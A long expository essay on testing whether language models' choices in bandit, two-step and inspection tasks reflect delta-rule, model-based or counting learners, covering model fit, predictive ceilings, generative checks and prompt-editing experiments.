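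In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (2018), many of the same researchers proposed that the brain has a similar arrangement. Dopamine-driven learning would slowly adjust connections in the prefrontal cortex, whose activity would then carry out a second, faster learning algorithm. If this is right, "model-free" could describe how the system was trained while "model-based" describes what it does during a game, and a single mixing weight would not distinguish the two.

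Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle*, trained networks on a version of the two-step task in which the transitions do reverse and a cue shows when. Each agent had two networks. One made the final choice, and the other tried to predict that choice as simply as possible. With carefully chosen settings, the first network showed the model-based pattern and the second the model-free one. Across a wider range of settings, either pattern could appear in either network, and mixtures were common. So the same task and architecture can produce either pattern or a mixture, depending on how strongly training favors simplicity.

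### GPT-3 and the spaceships

In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (a 2022 preprint, later published in *PNAS*), Binz and Schulz gave the two-step task to the largest GPT-3 model, which had no special training on it. They ran 200 games of 20 trips each at temperature zero. The prompt contained the story of the two planets and their aliens, along with the choice history.

GPT-3 was less likely to repeat its first choice after a rare landing than after a common one if it had found treasure ($t$ = −6.16, $p$ < 0.001), and more likely if it had found junk ($t$ = 2.33, $p$ = 0.01). Binz and Schulz wrote that these results together suggest GPT-3 "relies on a deliberate model-based approach".

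The statistical evidence is somewhat weaker than it looks. The reported degrees of freedom suggest that the tests treated all 3,800 choices that followed another trip as independent observations. These choices came from 200 games, and each choice within a game depends on the previous ones. The first result would probably hold up in a test that accounts for this dependence, but the second might not.

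The cover story is a bigger problem because it labels the choices as trips to planet X or planet Y, so the name of each option already indicates where it usually leads. After treasure on planet Y, a language model can pick the trip to Y just by associating "Y" with "treasure" in the text. This is the reward-as-cue habit, and here it requires no training on the task because the names supply the link. GPT-3 could therefore produce both results without learning anything about the 70% transition probability.

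Binz and Schulz didn't consider this explanation, but other parts of their paper fit it. They also tested whether GPT-3 could use a learned model to answer harder causal questions. They told it either that one substance in a wine cask causes two others or that the substances form a causal chain, then asked what would happen if someone added one of them by hand. GPT-3 gave the same predictions in both cases, though the right answers differ. It also gave the intuitive wrong answer to all three items of a test that rewards deliberation, which Binz and Schulz found hard to reconcile with a deliberate planner. Their discussion opens with Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic until an investigator found that it was reacting to the people watching.

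*CogBench* (2024), a set of psychological tests for language models, uses the same 20-trip games to score "model-basedness" in the two-step task. According to its description, choices that reflect the previous trip's second-stage state and reward suggest a model-based learner. The reward-as-cue player would also score highly, because its choices depend on these two things.

Tests of language models from 2025 and 2026 on the version with rare landings are hard to find. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (2024) gave Llama a deterministic variant, in which the signature can't appear because no landing is rare. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), a critique of a language model trained on human choices, states that any agent performing this task needs a mechanism that exploits the transition structure. The simulations by Akam and colleagues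 are a good reason to doubt that.

### A version that would test planning

A language model that clearly shows a model-based signature, in a version of the task where the confound from earlier beliefs is small, makes choices that depend on where the treasure was. This is enough to reject the simplest model-free learner, which credits only the ship it took.

Planning-like choices don't show that the language model predicts where each ship will land and compares the results. The distinction between model-free learning and planning also needs restating for a system that rereads its prompt at every choice. In people, model-free learning takes little computation at the moment of choice because the values are already stored, while planning takes more because it happens at that moment. A language model computes everything at the moment of choice, including any value that looks stored. So the question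 is whether that computation uses the ships' routes to work out what each ship is worth.

The version with reversed transitions comes closest to testing whether planning-like choices show planning. For a language model, the ships should have names unrelated to the planets, the prompt should leave out the routes, and the routes should swap partway through without announcement. With the reduced task's odds, a player with the fixed habit earns about 0.61 per trip before the swap. Afterwards the habit sends it to the wrong ship four times out of five, and it earns about 0.39, which is worse than choosing at random. A player that learns the new routes recovers after a few trips. Researchers have run the reversed-transition version with animals, and *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* lists it among the widely studied reward-learning tasks.

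A latent-state player could still pass without planning, by tracking four hidden states, one for each combination of routes and richer planet, and learning which ship to choose in each. Akam and colleagues point out that this is much more complicated than tracking two. A language model that first encounters the game in its prompt has had little chance to learn this strategy. A network trained on thousands of such games has had that chance, which is one reason passing would be stronger evidence of planning in GPT-3 than in the network that Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues trained. Results from newer language models would be harder to interpret, because their training data very probably included descriptions of the two-step task and its expected answers.

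An older test for planning would also help. Before the two-step task existed, psychologists changed the value of an outcome and checked whether an animal's choices changed before it had any new experience. Researchers could let a language model play 30 trips and then add one line to the prompt saying that treasure from planet Y is now worthless. On the very next trip, a player that knows the routes should avoid the ship that usually goes to Y. A player that has only stored a value for each ship has no reason to change, and neither does one that reacts to the last planet and payout. A language model could also pass by looking up in the record which ship had landed on Y most often, but it would then be using the routes to predict where a ship leads, which is what Akam and colleagues mean by model-based.

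## How much of the behavior a fitted model leaves unexplained

Researchers take a mixing weight or a learning rate from whichever model won their comparison. That model can still describe the choices badly, because a comparison only ranks the models that the researchers included. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* gives an example from the two-step task. On held-out participants, the hybrid model had a BIC of 255.2, about 3 points better than the 257.9 of a purely model-free one. An automated search, in which a language model wrote and revised short programs, found equations that scored about 221, roughly 34 points better than the hybrid.

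Large samples can make a small difference in fit look decisive. Wang and colleagues ran 200 games per condition, which contain 20,000 choices. If one learning model gave each choice a probability 1% higher than its rival did, its advantage would add up to about 200 points of log-likelihood. The model comparison would then give the better model a probability that rounds to 1.00, even if both models predicted the choices poorly.

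### The best possible score

To judge a fit by itself, a researcher needs to know the best score any model could reach. The usual score is the average loss, which is the negative log-likelihood per choice, and lower is better. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A model that always gives two machines equal chances of being chosen has an average loss of 0.693 nats.

If the player's choices are partly random, nobody can bring the loss down to zero. Suppose a language model responds to a certain prompt with F 90% of the time and with J 10% of the time. Even someone who knows these numbers can't predict when J will come up. The expected loss is

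$$-0.9\ln 0.9 - 0.1\ln 0.1 = 0.325$$

This is the entropy of the language model's own output distribution, and it is the predictive ceiling for this choice. (It is a ceiling on the quality of prediction, so it appears as the lowest possible loss.) A delta rule that gives F a probability of 0.8 has an expected loss of

$$-0.9\ln 0.8 - 0.1\ln 0.2 = 0.362$$

The delta rule's loss is therefore 0.037 nats above 0.325, the lowest any model could achieve. Random guessing gives a loss of 0.693, so the delta rule makes about 90% of the possible improvement over guessing.

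A researcher can send a language model the prompt for play 40 as often as needed, and with an open model can read the probability of each possible reply directly. The ceiling for a game is the average entropy over all the prompts in that game. Psychologists can't do this calculation for people, who go through a particular choice history once and then remember it.

Some providers don't return probabilities, so researchers have to estimate them by sampling. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* measured how well five language models predict human choices by collecting 150 replies for each decision and using the share that matched the person's choice as the estimate. This method is somewhat coarse. If the true probability is 0.9, an estimate from 150 independent replies will typically be off by about 0.02, and a reply with a probability of 0.001 will probably never appear.

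The ceiling also depends on the temperature setting, which sharpens or flattens the output probabilities. For the language model above, which favors F with probability 0.9 at a temperature of 1, the ceilings are:

| Temperature setting | Probability of F | Predictive ceiling (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.988 | 0.066 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.325 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.562 |

### Noise at temperature zero

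Schubert, Hayes and their colleagues set the temperature to zero. A language model then almost always gives the same reply to the same prompt, though *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* notes that repeated calls sometimes differ. A perfect model of its choices would therefore have a loss of almost exactly zero, so nearly all the noise in a softmax fit comes from the fitted model's failure to predict those choices.

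The fitted inverse temperature depends partly on how well the learning rule predicts the language model's choices. Suppose that on 90% of trials the language model picks the machine to which a delta rule assigns the higher value, and that the two machines' values always differ by 0.2. The best-fitting inverse temperature is the one at which softmax gives that machine a probability of 0.9, which is $\ln 9 / 0.2$, or about 11. A better learning rule with the same value differences might assign the higher value to the chosen machine on 97% of trials. Its fitted inverse temperature would be about 17 for the same choices. If a rule predicted every choice, the estimate would rise to the highest value the researchers allowed.

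Psychologists often interpret a low inverse temperature in a person as exploration or carelessness. For a language model at temperature zero, it mainly shows how often the fitted rule is wrong. The rule that is right on 90% of trials has a loss of 0.325 nats per choice. That is the lowest expected loss possible for a player who chooses F with probability 0.9, but all of it is error if the player is deterministic.

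### Flexible baselines

Psychologists can't directly observe a person's choice probabilities, so they estimate how predictable people are by training a neural network with few assumptions to predict the same choices, as a baseline. If the network predicts better than a classic model for people outside the training data, the classic model is missing something systematic. The network's accuracy is only a lower limit on predictability, because a better network or more data might improve it.

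In *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues collected more than 600,000 choices from 862 people, who chose among four options whose payoffs drifted. They tried 48 variants of the delta rule and kept the best, which has six parameters and includes forgetting and a tendency to repeat or avoid the last choice. They then replaced parts of it with small neural networks, lifting one restriction at a time, and compared all these models with a recurrent network that had no such structure. The scores below are the typical probabilities that each model gave to new participants' choices; guessing would score 0.25.

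| Model | What it can use to update an option's value | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Best classic model | the option's old value and the reward, in a fixed equation | 0.606 |
| Same structure with free equations | the same inputs, combined in any way | 0.608 |
| With context | also the values of the other options | 0.654 |
| With memory | the reward and a flexible memory of past rewards | 0.683 |
| Unrestricted recurrent network | everything, with no built-in structure | 0.683 |

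The second row is the most awkward for a realist. When Eckstein and colleagues let a neural network learn any update rule from the old value and the reward, the rule it learned was close to the delta rule. The delta rule was therefore about the best rule that uses only those two inputs, and the loss fell only when the network could use other information. The version with memory computes an option's value afresh from the latest reward and adjusts it using a memory of earlier rewards over several timescales, rather than keeping a running estimate that prediction errors correct.

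Some of the unexplained behavior also followed recognizable patterns. After choosing the same option twice, people were more likely to stay if its reward had just gone up. The classic model does the opposite because it uses a running average, which a high earlier reward raises. People also tended to try all four options in turn and then stay with one for a long stretch. They chose the same option 6.9 times in a row on average, compared with 4.5 for the version with free equations.

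Part of the gap may come from differences between people. Eckstein and colleagues fitted one set of parameters to everyone, and a recurrent network can infer from someone's early choices how that person tends to play. After further analyses, they concluded that these differences don't explain their main results, but may contribute.

*Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* (Ji-An, Benna and Mattar, 2025) used a very small baseline. It fitted recurrent networks with only a few units to the choices of individual animals and people. These networks often predicted choices better than classic models and about as well as much larger networks. With so few units, researchers can plot how each outcome changes the network's state and see what the classic models lack, such as a learning rate that varies with the learner's current state. The behavior that classic models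 miss in these tasks therefore seems to need only a few variables, updated in a richer way than those models allow.

Language models suit this method because they can play thousands of games cheaply and runs of the same model differ little. Researchers should test the baseline on new reward sequences, though, because a language model at temperature zero will repeat a game almost exactly if it receives the same rewards, and a flexible network could memorize that game. Where the output probabilities are available, researchers don't need the baseline to find the ceiling, but it can still help show what a learning rule leaves out.

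### Letting the fitted model play by itself

In a generative check, the researcher has the fitted model play the game using its own past choices and rewards, then compares the simulated games with the real ones. Ordinary fitting is a less strict test because the model receives the real player's full history up to that point before each prediction, so a bad prediction on play 30 does not affect the prediction on play 31.

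A model can predict choices well and still fail to learn from rewards. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a model that ignores rewards and repeats its last choice with a fixed probability. In its reversal learning task, one machine pays on 80% of plays and the other on 20%, and these odds swap after trial 50. A player might pick the better machine from the start, notice the swap after a few losses, and switch only once in 100 trials. A repetition model that stays with probability 0.99 gives this player's choices a typical probability of about 0.95. It predicts only the switch badly, and the switch is the choice that shows learning. When the model generates its own choices, it also switches about once in 100 trials, but at a random time. The paper's simulated player was noisier, but the repetition model still predicted its choices reasonably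 well and failed to adapt when generating its own.

Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) ran generative checks on language models in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*. They used an inspection game, in which an employee decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. People and language models played the employee for 150 trials against a program that adapted to them. The candidate models of their behavior were a delta rule that learns only from payoffs, a model that predicts the employer's moves from its past moves (fictitious play), a model that also considers how the employer will react to the employee's moves (influence play), and a baseline that chooses to work at a fixed rate and learns nothing.

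With an ordinary prompt at temperature zero, the delta rule won for DeepSeek and GPT-4.1. Sohail and colleagues then simulated 2,000 sets of games from each winning model. They counted a statistic as reproduced if more than 97.5% of the simulated averages were within 0.05 of the real average. The table's third column shows their reported fit scores converted into a typical probability per choice.

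| Player | Winning model | Probability given to real choices | Share of trials worked, real / simulated | Rate of switching, real / simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | influence play | 0.54 | 0.336 / 0.352 | 0.455 / 0.479 |
| GPT-5 | influence play | 0.57 | 0.343 / 0.324 | 0.531 / 0.426 |
| GPT-4.1 | delta rule | 0.84 | 0.048 / 0.591 | 0.044 / 0.091 |
| DeepSeek | delta rule | 0.95 | 0.014 / 0.662 | 0.004 / 0.066 |

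The fitted models that predicted choices best were the worst at reproducing them. DeepSeek shirked on nearly every trial, but a player simulated with the delta rule fitted to it worked on two thirds of trials. The simulated player also earned more, 0.54 per trial against DeepSeek's 0.36, probably because it learned from its payoffs and DeepSeek hardly seems to have done so. The fitted models reproduced none of the three statistics for either DeepSeek or GPT-4.1. Influence play reproduced all three for people, whose choices were barely more predictable than coin flips.

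DeepSeek's 0.95 is only slightly better than the roughly 0.94 reached by the reference that learns nothing, because a player who always does the same thing is easy to predict. The remaining loss, about 0.047 nats per choice, adds up to 7 nats over a game. The delta rule therefore gives a typical DeepSeek game a probability of less than one in a thousand, even though DeepSeek plays much the same game every time.

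The two kinds of test are connected because the probability of a whole game is the product of the probabilities of its choices. A model that matched the player's probabilities on every possible history would produce whole games with the right frequencies and pass any generative check. A model that fails a generative check must therefore fall short of the ceiling on some histories, however small the average loss.

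Another reason not to take the delta rule literally here is that Sohail and colleagues gave the language models only the last ten trials in the prompt. The current value in a delta rule depends on every earlier reward, including those from trials no longer in the prompt.

Sohail and colleagues describe the delta rule as inadequate for these players and attribute its failure to the players' rigid choices. When the prompt asked the language models to predict the employer's move before choosing, fictitious play or influence play fit best, and the simulations reproduced seven of nine statistics. But that prompt more or less tells the language models to take the step that fictitious play and influence play describe, so the success of these two models is weak evidence about what the language models do without that instruction.

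### Centaur

A model can predict human decisions accurately without making them the way people do. The best example so far is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues presented in *Nature* in 2025, in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They further trained Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, on the text records of 160 psychology experiments, with more than ten million human decisions. Centaur predicts the decisions of people outside its training data very well, and Binz and colleagues consider it a step toward a unified theory of cognition. But its accuracy doesn't show that people choose between slot machines the way a transformer with 70 billion weights does.

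*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* calls this inference the ascription fallacy, the mistake of crediting an AI system with the process that explains the same behavior in people. It argues that Centaur's success is unsurprising because its training rewarded only agreement with human choices. Many internal organizations could have achieved that agreement. It also used the two-step task to test five other language models that had not been trained on human choices. When given a description of the task, these models came close to Centaur's fit, and some of the differences were not statistically significant.

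This comparison used 300 human decisions, two on each of 150 trials. In a sample that small, a real difference in fit could easily go undetected, so finding no significant difference is weak evidence that the models fit equally well. But the argument about training doesn't depend on this experiment.

Namazova and colleagues tested Centaur on reversal learning, both predicting a player's choices and playing by itself. It predicted the choices better than the Llama model it came from, but when it played alone it adapted less well after the machines' payoffs swapped, and in some runs it kept choosing the same machine to the end. The choices it predicted came from a simulated delta-rule player, not from people, so this test shows only that Centaur can predict a learner well without behaving like one.

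The other two tests used human data. In the horizon task, people explore more when they have six free choices ahead of them than when they have only one. Centaur was trained on data from this task and predicted people's choices about as well as a delta rule did, but it showed no such effect when it played alone. The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, where players have to work out a hidden sorting rule that changes without warning, was not in Centaur's training data. Centaur predicted people's choices on this test less well than a specialized model did, and it made far more errors than people when it played alone.

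Binz and colleagues' paper partly answers the charge that they rely on prediction alone. It reports that when Centaur was given its own earlier choices, it earned about as much as people in the horizon task and explored uncertain options to a similar degree. The runs by Namazova and colleagues don't support the claim about exploration. Binz and colleagues also report that Centaur's internal activity corresponds more closely to human brain activity than it did before the additional training. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* argues that this similarity is only a correlation, which could arise because the model and the people deal with the same task descriptions and responses. It also reports high alignment with brain activity in language models without this training. A claim about mechanism requires evidence beyond choices, which the brain data provide. But these data can't show that Centaur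 has acquired a human process, because untuned models also score highly on the same measure.

### What a perfect score would show

Even if a delta rule fitted to a language model with readable probabilities has a loss equal to the ceiling, the fit might be misleading, because a program can reach a perfect score by reading the choice it is supposed to predict. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* rejects programs that have access to the current choice to prevent this. It also scrambles later trials and checks that earlier predictions stay the same.

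If the score is genuine, the language model's choice probabilities match those of a delta rule on the histories in the data. This is a strong result about behavior, but it does not identify the steps that produce the probabilities, because the equivalent weighted sum over the prompt would have exactly the same loss.

A gap is more informative about mechanism. If the delta rule clearly falls short of a ceiling that researchers can read directly, the language model is not running only the delta rule with softmax. A realist can respond that it runs the delta rule plus something more, such as a habit of repeating choices. That may be true, but Eckstein and colleagues' study is a reason for caution. The best update rule for a stored value looked like a delta rule for their participants too, and then a model with a better memory predicted the choices without any stored value to correct.

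The ceiling also holds only for the histories the researcher has tested. DeepSeek shirked throughout nearly all of its games in the inspection task, so the fit hardly constrained the delta rule's predictions after a run of work. Researchers can give a language model any history, including one it would never produce itself. For example, they could give DeepSeek a history of ten trials of work with good payoffs and compare its next choice with the delta rule's prediction.

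## Experiments on which rival learning algorithms disagree

Giving DeepSeek a history it would never produce itself is informative only if the candidate algorithms predict different choices after that history. Researchers can check this before collecting data by running each candidate's equations on a computer.

### Simulating the rivals first

*The Importance of Falsification in Computational Cognitive Modeling* (Palminteri, Wyart and Koechlin, 2017) turned this check into a procedure. Before the experiment, the researcher simulates the competing models on the planned task, over a wide range of parameter values. If the models behave alike, the researcher changes the task or the list of models and tries again. The list should include at least one model that produces the effect of interest and one that can't. After fitting, the researcher runs a generative check on all the models, not only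 the best-fitting one.

These experiments aim to provide grounds for rejecting a model outright, which a BIC comparison never does. In one example, people judged sequences of 2 to 16 tilted patterns. One model attributed the randomness in people's answers to the final choice, and another with the same number of parameters attributed it to the reasoning along the way. In simulations, the first model's answers were equally variable at every sequence length, while the second's were more variable for longer sequences. People's answers also became more variable with length, which ruled out the first model. That rejection is final, but a later experiment may refute the second model too.

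Palminteri and colleagues also used simulated choices, for which the true model was known, to show that comparing fits can pick the wrong model. They generated the choices from a delta rule with random noise in its values, in a game where the better option changed after 15 plays. An ordinary delta rule reproduced the resulting shift in choices well. A model that follows its own recent choices and ignores rewards did not, yet it predicted individual choices better because the noise had made successive choices resemble each other. A researcher looking only at fit would have concluded that a reward learner was acting out of habit.

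The formal version of this advice is optimal experimental design. The researcher assigns each model $m$ a prior probability and chooses the design $d$ whose outcome $c$ should reveal most about which model is right:

$$U(d) = \sum_m p(m) \sum_c P(c \mid m, d)\,\log_2 \frac{P(c \mid m, d)}{P(c \mid d)}$$

With two equally probable models, a perfect test scores 1 bit and a useless one 0.

### The order test

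One simple test is to change the order of the rewards, because a delta rule gives recent rewards more weight, while a Bayesian learner that assumes a fixed reward probability only counts wins and losses. Suppose machine F has paid 1, 1, 0, 0. With a starting value of 0.5 and a learning rate of 0.3, the delta rule's value goes 0.65, 0.755, 0.53, 0.37. If the same rewards come in the order 0, 0, 1, 1, it ends at 0.63. The Bayesian learner estimates (2 + 1) / (4 + 2) = 0.5 both times.

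The table adds a delta rule with the two learning rates that Schubert and colleagues first fitted to Claude, and a player that remembers only the latest reward.

| Rewards from F | Delta rule, rate 0.3 | Delta rule, rates 0.87 and 0.10 | Counting | Latest reward only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.37 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.63 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0.52 | 0.97 | 0.50 | 1 |

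The last two rows have the same number of wins and the same final reward, so only a player that weights the earlier rewards by age will tell them apart. A player that repeats its own choices out of habit treats all three histories alike, because each is four plays of F.

If machine J is worth 0.5 and the inverse temperature is 5, the delta rule with a rate of 0.3 picks F with probability 0.34 after the first history and 0.66 after the second. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) defines a measure that swaps two observations and records how far the network's predicted probabilities move. In this example, the measure would be about 0.31 for the delta rule and 0 for the counting learner.

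The test is weak when the learning rate is low. For $n$ wins and $n$ losses in a row, the delta rule's values after the two orders differ by

$$\big(1 - (1-\alpha)^n\big)^2$$

With two wins and two losses, the difference is 0.26 for a learning rate of 0.3 but only 0.03 for a rate of 0.09, the lowest that Wang and colleagues fitted. With five of each, the differences are 0.69 and 0.14. According to the design formula, one choice after 1, 1, 0, 0 yields 0.018 bits about whether the player counts or uses a delta rule with a rate of 0.3. One choice after five wins and five losses yields 0.104 bits, almost six times as much.

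### Reordered evidence in language models

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a related property, called the martingale property. If a learner is Bayesian and treats order as irrelevant, its prediction for a much later toss should equal, on average, its prediction for the next one. They gave language models, including Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, records of coin tosses and had each one continue the record with its own tosses. The counting learner has the martingale property. For example, after two wins and two losses it predicts 0.5. An imagined win would raise the estimate to 0.57 and an imagined loss would lower it to 0.43. Both are equally likely, so the average stays at 0.5.

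After 50 observed tosses, most models passed when they generated 25 more, but failures were more common when they generated 100. In a version with numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

The test can't distinguish the rivals in the table, though, because the delta rule passes it too. At a value of 0.37, the rule predicts a win with probability 0.37, raising the value to 0.559, and a loss with probability 0.63, lowering it to 0.259. The average is again 0.37. The martingale property is necessary but not sufficient for ignoring order, and the main experiments never reordered the observed tosses.

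Falck and colleagues also measured how fast a model's uncertainty shrinks as it sees more tosses, and this check does separate the two algorithms. A counting learner becomes steadily more certain, while a delta rule with a constant learning rate doesn't. Uncertainty shrank more slowly than it should in Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, and at close to the right speed in Mistral and the largest GPT-3. The slow shrinking could come from a preference for recent evidence, although Falck and colleagues describe it as inefficiency.

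In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) later gave Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba, the same observations in 16 different orders, and its predictions changed. The variance across orders was 0.0051, or a typical shift of about 0.07 in a predicted probability. The predictions of a delta rule with a rate of 0.3 would shift by about 0.21 on long, balanced sequences, so in this task the model looks closer to counting than to that delta rule.

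Much of the effect came from the position numbers that mark each token's place in a transformer's input. Restarting the numbering for every observation cut the variance about 21-fold but made the predictions slightly worse. Chlon and colleagues argue that order effects of this size rule out exact Bayesian inference but add little to the loss. After 256 observations of 0s and 1s, the 7-billion-parameter model's loss was only 0.020 bits per prediction above that of a Bayesian reference.

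*Elicitation Matters* (2026) compared a language model with a Gaussian process, a statistical method for estimating a curve from scattered points. The order of the points never affected the Gaussian process's final state, but it could change the language model's answers. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) moved one piece of evidence between positions 1, 4, 7 and 10 in a list otherwise filled with identical padding. It measured how much more the evidence counted in first position and found that this bias was lower in models that wrote out their reasoning. A preference for the earliest item would count against any delta rule with a constant learning rate, because such a rule always gives the latest item the most weight.

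These studies measured predictions or judgments rather than choices for reward, so they don't show that a language model playing a bandit task would weight its evidence the same way.

### Editing the prompt

Researchers can edit a language model's record of past plays, which no psychologist can do with a person's memory.

Sending the model the same prompt repeatedly shows how often it picks each machine after one particular history. This distinguishes a player that averages past rewards from one that recalls a single past reward at random. At an inverse temperature of 50, 20 repeats would usually be enough to tell apart the two players from the earlier example. The researcher needs either a sampling temperature above zero or the model's output probabilities.

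Changing one past reward shows how much weight it has. Suppose the model has played F ten times and the researcher changes one reward from 0 to 1. The table shows how much this raises each player's value for F.

| Reward changed | Delta rule, rate 0.3 | Counting | Latest reward only | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play 10 | 0.30 | 0.083 | 1 | 0 |
| Play 9 | 0.21 | 0.083 | 0 | 0 |
| Play 6 | 0.072 | 0.083 | 0 | 0 |
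| Play 1 | 0.012 | 0.083 | 0 | 0 |

With all ten edits, the researcher can see the shape of the weighting without first fitting a model, even a shape that none of these players has, such as extra weight on the first play.

Rival learning algorithms can respond in opposite ways when a whole line is deleted from the record of past plays. If the deleted line shows a play of F that paid nothing, a player that learns from rewards should choose F more often, while a player that repeats its frequent choices should choose F less often because the record now shows one fewer play of F.

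Moving lines in the prompt distinguishes the delta rule from a network that weights lines by their position. In the earlier case, F pays 1, 0 and 1, with six plays of J between the second and third plays of F. The delta rule gives F a value of 0.62 wherever the plays of J appear. The network gives F a value of 0.88 in the original order and 0.67 if the researcher moves the six plays of J to the start.

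A researcher can also put false rewards in the record of past play. A record showing five plays of F with no reward distinguishes habit from value learning. A delta-rule learner with a learning rate of 0.3 lowers its value for F from 0.5 to 0.08. If J is worth 0.5 and the inverse temperature is 5, it picks F again with probability 0.11. A player that repeats its last choice out of habit, whatever the reward, picks F again with probability 0.9 if that is its usual rate of repetition.

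Masking old plays shows how far back the model uses its record. Suppose F won 35 of 50 plays but only 4 of the last 10. Masking the first 40 plays lowers the counting learner's estimate from 0.69 to 0.42 but changes the delta rule's value by at most 0.03.

None of these edits separates a running value from the exactly equivalent weighted sum.

Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, ran the largest masking experiment of this kind, on eight small language models that they had trained to predict people's choices, as Binz and colleagues had done with Centaur. Across 27 psychology experiments, they removed parts of the prompt and measured how much of the model's advantage over guessing remained:

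$$R = \frac{\ln k - \text{loss with the edited prompt}}{\ln k - \text{loss with the full prompt}}$$

Here $k$ is the number of options, and $\ln k$ is the loss from guessing. Without the instructions, $R$ was 0.84. It fell to −0.12 when Oh and Gobet also replaced what people had seen and earned with vague placeholders ("some points"), and to −0.26 when they left little more than the record of past choices. Earlier studies had found that the choice record alone preserves much of Centaur's accuracy. Oh and Gobet think this holds for some tasks but not on average.

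A model that only lacked information should drop to guessing, where $R$ is 0. These models had negative values, so they did worse than guessing and must have been confidently wrong. They had trained only on complete prompts, and some of the damage may come from the unfamiliar format rather than the missing content. Using incorrect rewards that look normal avoids much of this problem. The experiment also tested models that predict other people's choices, and a model that plays for itself may work differently.

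Oh and Gobet shuffled past trials as well. Shuffling hardly changed the models' predictions in a task where people judge unrelated sets of pictures, but did change them in a task where each offer depends on the person's last answer. Sensitivity to order is therefore not always a flaw. The optimal strategy also depends on the order of past trials in a bandit task whose reward probabilities drift.

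### Habit and memory in place of reinforcement learning

Sharper tests have changed how some psychologists explain human learning. Psychologists had long used reinforcement learning to explain how people learn by trial and error which response goes with each stimulus. Anne Collins, who co-wrote the modeling guide with Wilson, studied such tasks in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account of human reward-based learning* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025). Her model combines habit and working memory, and neither part computes a value from prediction errors. Sensorimotor AI's *RL Debates 5* (2025) summarizes her presentation of the paper.

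One part is working memory, which is fast and uses rewards but holds only a few items and forgets. The other is a habit that strengthens the link between a stimulus and a response every time the person makes that response, rewarded or not. Working memory gets most responses right early on, so the habit mainly strengthens correct ones. Together they produce behavior that looks like that of a learner that slowly accumulates reward.

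The two accounts make different predictions about errors. Suppose there are three possible keys, each with a value of 0.5. After a wrong press, a delta rule with a learning rate of 0.3 and an inverse temperature of 5 lowers the chance of pressing the same key again from 0.33 to 0.19. The habit, which ignores outcomes, raises that chance or leaves it unchanged. When people had to learn many associations at once, so that working memory could help little, they did not avoid their earlier errors. This result contradicts the standard reinforcement learning models and fits the habit account.

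*AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* found something similar in human bandit data. An automated search produced a program that seemed to update the chosen option's value with a gradual, error-driven rule. Automatic simplification then showed that overwriting the old value with the latest reward was enough, and gradual updating remained only for the unchosen options. The simplified program predicts that the latest reward makes people repeat a choice, whereas all earlier rewards push them to switch. Under a standard delta rule, earlier rewards from the same option should also favor repeating it.

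Collins's result doesn't transfer directly to language models, because her key manipulation, varying the number of things to learn at once, relies on the limits of human memory. But a habit of repeating past choices regardless of outcome is a serious rival explanation for a system trained to continue text, since patterns in text tend to continue. The record of five unrewarded plays of F would test for this habit.

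### Similar averages, different learning

Horowitz and Plonsky (2025) show in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* why researchers should look at individual choices as well as averages. They had GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and 110 people play four games of 100 rounds, choosing between two options in each round. After every choice, players saw what both options had paid.

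In one game, the safe option always paid 0. The risky option paid +1 in 90% of rounds and −10 in the rest, so it was slightly worse on average. People chose the risky option 71% of the time, and the language models chose it 74% to 90% of the time, depending on the model and prompt format. Both seemed to give the rare loss too little weight, a well-known human bias.

A player that picks whichever option did better in the last round would also choose the risky option about 90% of the time, and the language models behaved much like this player. Averaged over the four games, its choices matched the models' on 78% to 91% of rounds, depending on model and format, and matched people's on 67%. After a loss of 10, the models avoided the risky option in the next round, but one round later they chose it almost as often as before.

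People, by contrast, were most willing to take the risk three rounds after the loss and then became more cautious again. They also tended to change their choice after any surprise. After choosing the safe option, 58% switched to the risky one if it had just lost 10, compared with 48% if it had just paid 1. Horowitz and Plonsky attribute this behavior to a search for regularities in the payouts, and suggest testing the explanation with payouts that do follow a pattern.

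The delta rule can produce the language models' pattern with a learning rate close to 1, but it can't produce the human pattern at any rate, because the weight it gives a past reward only falls with time. Comparing only the averages would not have revealed either fact.

In one of the games the rival algorithms agree, so matching Gemini's choices is little evidence for any one of them. The better option paid 8 whenever the other paid 6, and both paid nothing otherwise. A player that compares average payoffs almost always picks the better option, and it made the same choice as Gemini on 96% of rounds when the prompt contained the full record. That figure is how often Gemini picked the better option, and many other rules would pick it too.

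### Unlisted rivals and changing strategies

An experiment can only distinguish between the algorithms that researchers have thought of. The two-step task was several years old when researchers added another candidate, a planner with a mistaken model of the task, which is the rival in *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?* The transfer test of Hayes and colleagues was well designed because it distinguished absolute from relative values, but it doesn't show how a language model computes either.

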